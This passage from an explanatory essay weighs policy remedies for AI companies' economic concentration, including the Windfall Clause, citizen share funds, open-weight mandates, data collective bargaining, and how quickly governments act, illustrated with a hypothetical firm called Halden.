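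A country acting alone still has some options. It can tax data centres, since existing ones can't move and few places have enough spare electricity for new ones. It can also tax sales to customers who live there, which Halden could escape only by giving up those customers. Halden's home government may retaliate, however. Canada dropped a tax on digital services in June 2025 after the United States broke off trade talks. Trammell and Patel's argument is therefore strongest for small countries and for the long run, when owners choose where to put each new generation of machines.

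### The Windfall Clause

Before they know who will win, companies could also promise to share their profits. *The Windfall Clause* (Cullen O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposes that AI developers sign a binding commitment to give away part of any profits that are extraordinarily large compared with world output. The rate would rise in brackets, as with income tax.

Suppose the clause takes nothing from profit below 0.1% of world output, 1% of the part between 0.1 and 1%, 20% of the part between 1 and 10%, and half of anything above that. With world output at $100 trillion, Halden would pay:

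| Halden's yearly profit | Payment | Share of profit | Per person, among 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion (1% of world output) | $9 billion | 0.9% | about $1 |
| $10 trillion (10% of world output) | $1.81 trillion | 18% | about $226 |

A company would pay 1% of the first $900 billion in profit above the threshold and 20% of the next $9 trillion. Unless the brackets started lower, a company could become larger than any in history and still pay very little. At the pace of its latest quarter, Nvidia's profit is already about 0.2% of world output, and it would owe roughly $1.35 billion a year, or half a percent of that profit.

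O'Keefe and co-authors think firms might sign a windfall clause because the promise costs almost nothing today and could win them goodwill from employees, the public and governments. But by the time the payment was due, the firm might be powerful enough to break its promise or change the terms. OpenAI capped its investors' returns, with anything above the cap going to its non-profit, but removed the caps in its 2025 restructuring. A contract that outside beneficiaries could enforce in court would be harder to cancel. Governments could also require firms to sign before they receive public contracts or permits, although the clause would then be close to a tax.

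### Public and citizen shareholdings

If the public owned part of the AI companies, it would gain automatically as they grew. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an investment fund built on oil income since 1982. Sam Altman proposed a similar fund for the whole United States in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. Large companies would give the fund new shares worth 2.5% of their market value every year, and the fund would pay all adult citizens. After ten years, the fund would own about 22% of each company.

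How much the public gains depends on how the fund gets its shares. If the government buys them on the stock market, the price already includes expected growth, so it gains only if the company does better than investors expect. A levy paid in new shares gives the public part of the expected growth too. It also takes no cash out of the business, so it slows expansion less than a cash tax of the same size. However, it dilutes existing shareholders, and founders and investors might start their next company elsewhere.

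A government can own shares in a firm without controlling it. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, but it accepted no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. At Anthropic, a public fund with 22% of the Class A shares would have only about 11% of the general vote and no say in choosing most of the board. A government that wanted influence would have to demand voting rights or a board seat, and those would give more power to whoever ran the government.

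A state that owns part of a company profits when the company overcharges customers, so it may regulate the company less strictly. Norway limits this conflict by having its central bank manage its oil fund, which holds small stakes in thousands of foreign companies. The same approach would be harder for the United States, where the AI companies are domestic and a few of them could make up most of an American fund's value. Giving shares directly to citizens would reduce politicians' temptation to interfere, but people short of money might soon sell theirs to the rich.

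### Wider access to models, compute and data

Competition from open-weight models already limits what developers can charge. A government could strengthen it by paying developers to publish the weights of older models, or by requiring publication a year or two after a model's release. Developers would keep a temporary lead but lose their permanent monopoly on any model. But nobody can recall a published model if it turns out to help people make biological weapons. A safety review before publication would reduce that danger, and the most dangerous models would have to stay closed.

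Free models are of limited use to people who can't afford to run them. The European Union plans to use a €20 billion fund to support up to five very large public-private AI data centres. The fund is roughly a tenth of what Alphabet plans to spend on infrastructure in 2026. Public compute on this scale could help universities test models and startups train specialised ones, but it would not create an equal competitor to Google. Requiring cloud companies to rent to all customers on the same terms would cost the public far less, but it would not help if a company kept most of its chips for itself.

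Data might give people outside the AI industry some bargaining power. Information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero, and writers and researchers earn little from information that makes an AI company's product better. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that they form organisations to negotiate together over payment, reporting and what a developer may do with their work.

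Acting together can be a large advantage. Suppose a developer needs the archives of any 60 out of 100 similar newspapers. No single newspaper can demand much, because the developer can replace it. If 41 refuse together, only 59 remain and the developer has to negotiate. Regulators might treat such a group as an illegal cartel, so Vincent and colleagues ask for a "safe harbor", a rule that explicitly permits such joint bargaining.

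Some advocates of collective bargaining over data prefer it to relying on regulation alone, partly because AI companies have so much political influence. They also doubt that open models will be enough if the best closed models stay ahead or if only rich firms can profit from open ones. But developers have already copied much of the public internet, and a data strike can't undo that. The groups with the most bargaining power would therefore be those that control new information, such as hospitals with fresh medical records or journalists reporting today's news. Their power would shrink if models learned mainly from their own experiments or from data that other models produced.

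### Can governments act fast enough?

A remedy can work well against a firm of today's size and still come too late.

| Government action | Time needed | Growth of a firm that triples yearly | Growth at 2.4-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control letter | Hours | Almost none | Almost none |
| First stage of US merger review | 30 days | 9% | 7% |
| Most SAFE AI Act measures, once it is law | 18 months | 5.2-fold | 3.7-fold |
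| Monopoly case, up to a decision on remedies | About 5 years | 243-fold | 80-fold |
| Global minimum tax, from first plans in 2019 to first charges in 2024 | About 5 years | 243-fold | 80-fold |

If the government sued a firm that was tripling in size every year when it had 0.1% of the economy, the firm would have about 17% by the time the judge decided on a remedy, and it could still appeal. A firm growing 50% a year would be less than eight times as large after five years and have under 1% of the economy, so ordinary antitrust procedure could cope with it.

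Passing a law takes time too. Eleven AI bills got through committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A firm that grows while a bill is pending can spend more on lobbying against it.

Rules with automatic triggers avoid most of this delay if legislators pass them early. A tax bracket or a Windfall Clause takes more as soon as profit passes a threshold, without anyone having to win a new case. A share levy starts building the public's stake while the company is still small. Congress could also give a regulator emergency power to stop a firm's acquisitions or purchases of new compute for 90 days once the firm's share of the economy passed a set limit. A court would have to approve any extension. A firm that tripled every year would normally grow by about 31% in 90 days, so the judge would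 still be dealing with a company of roughly the same size.
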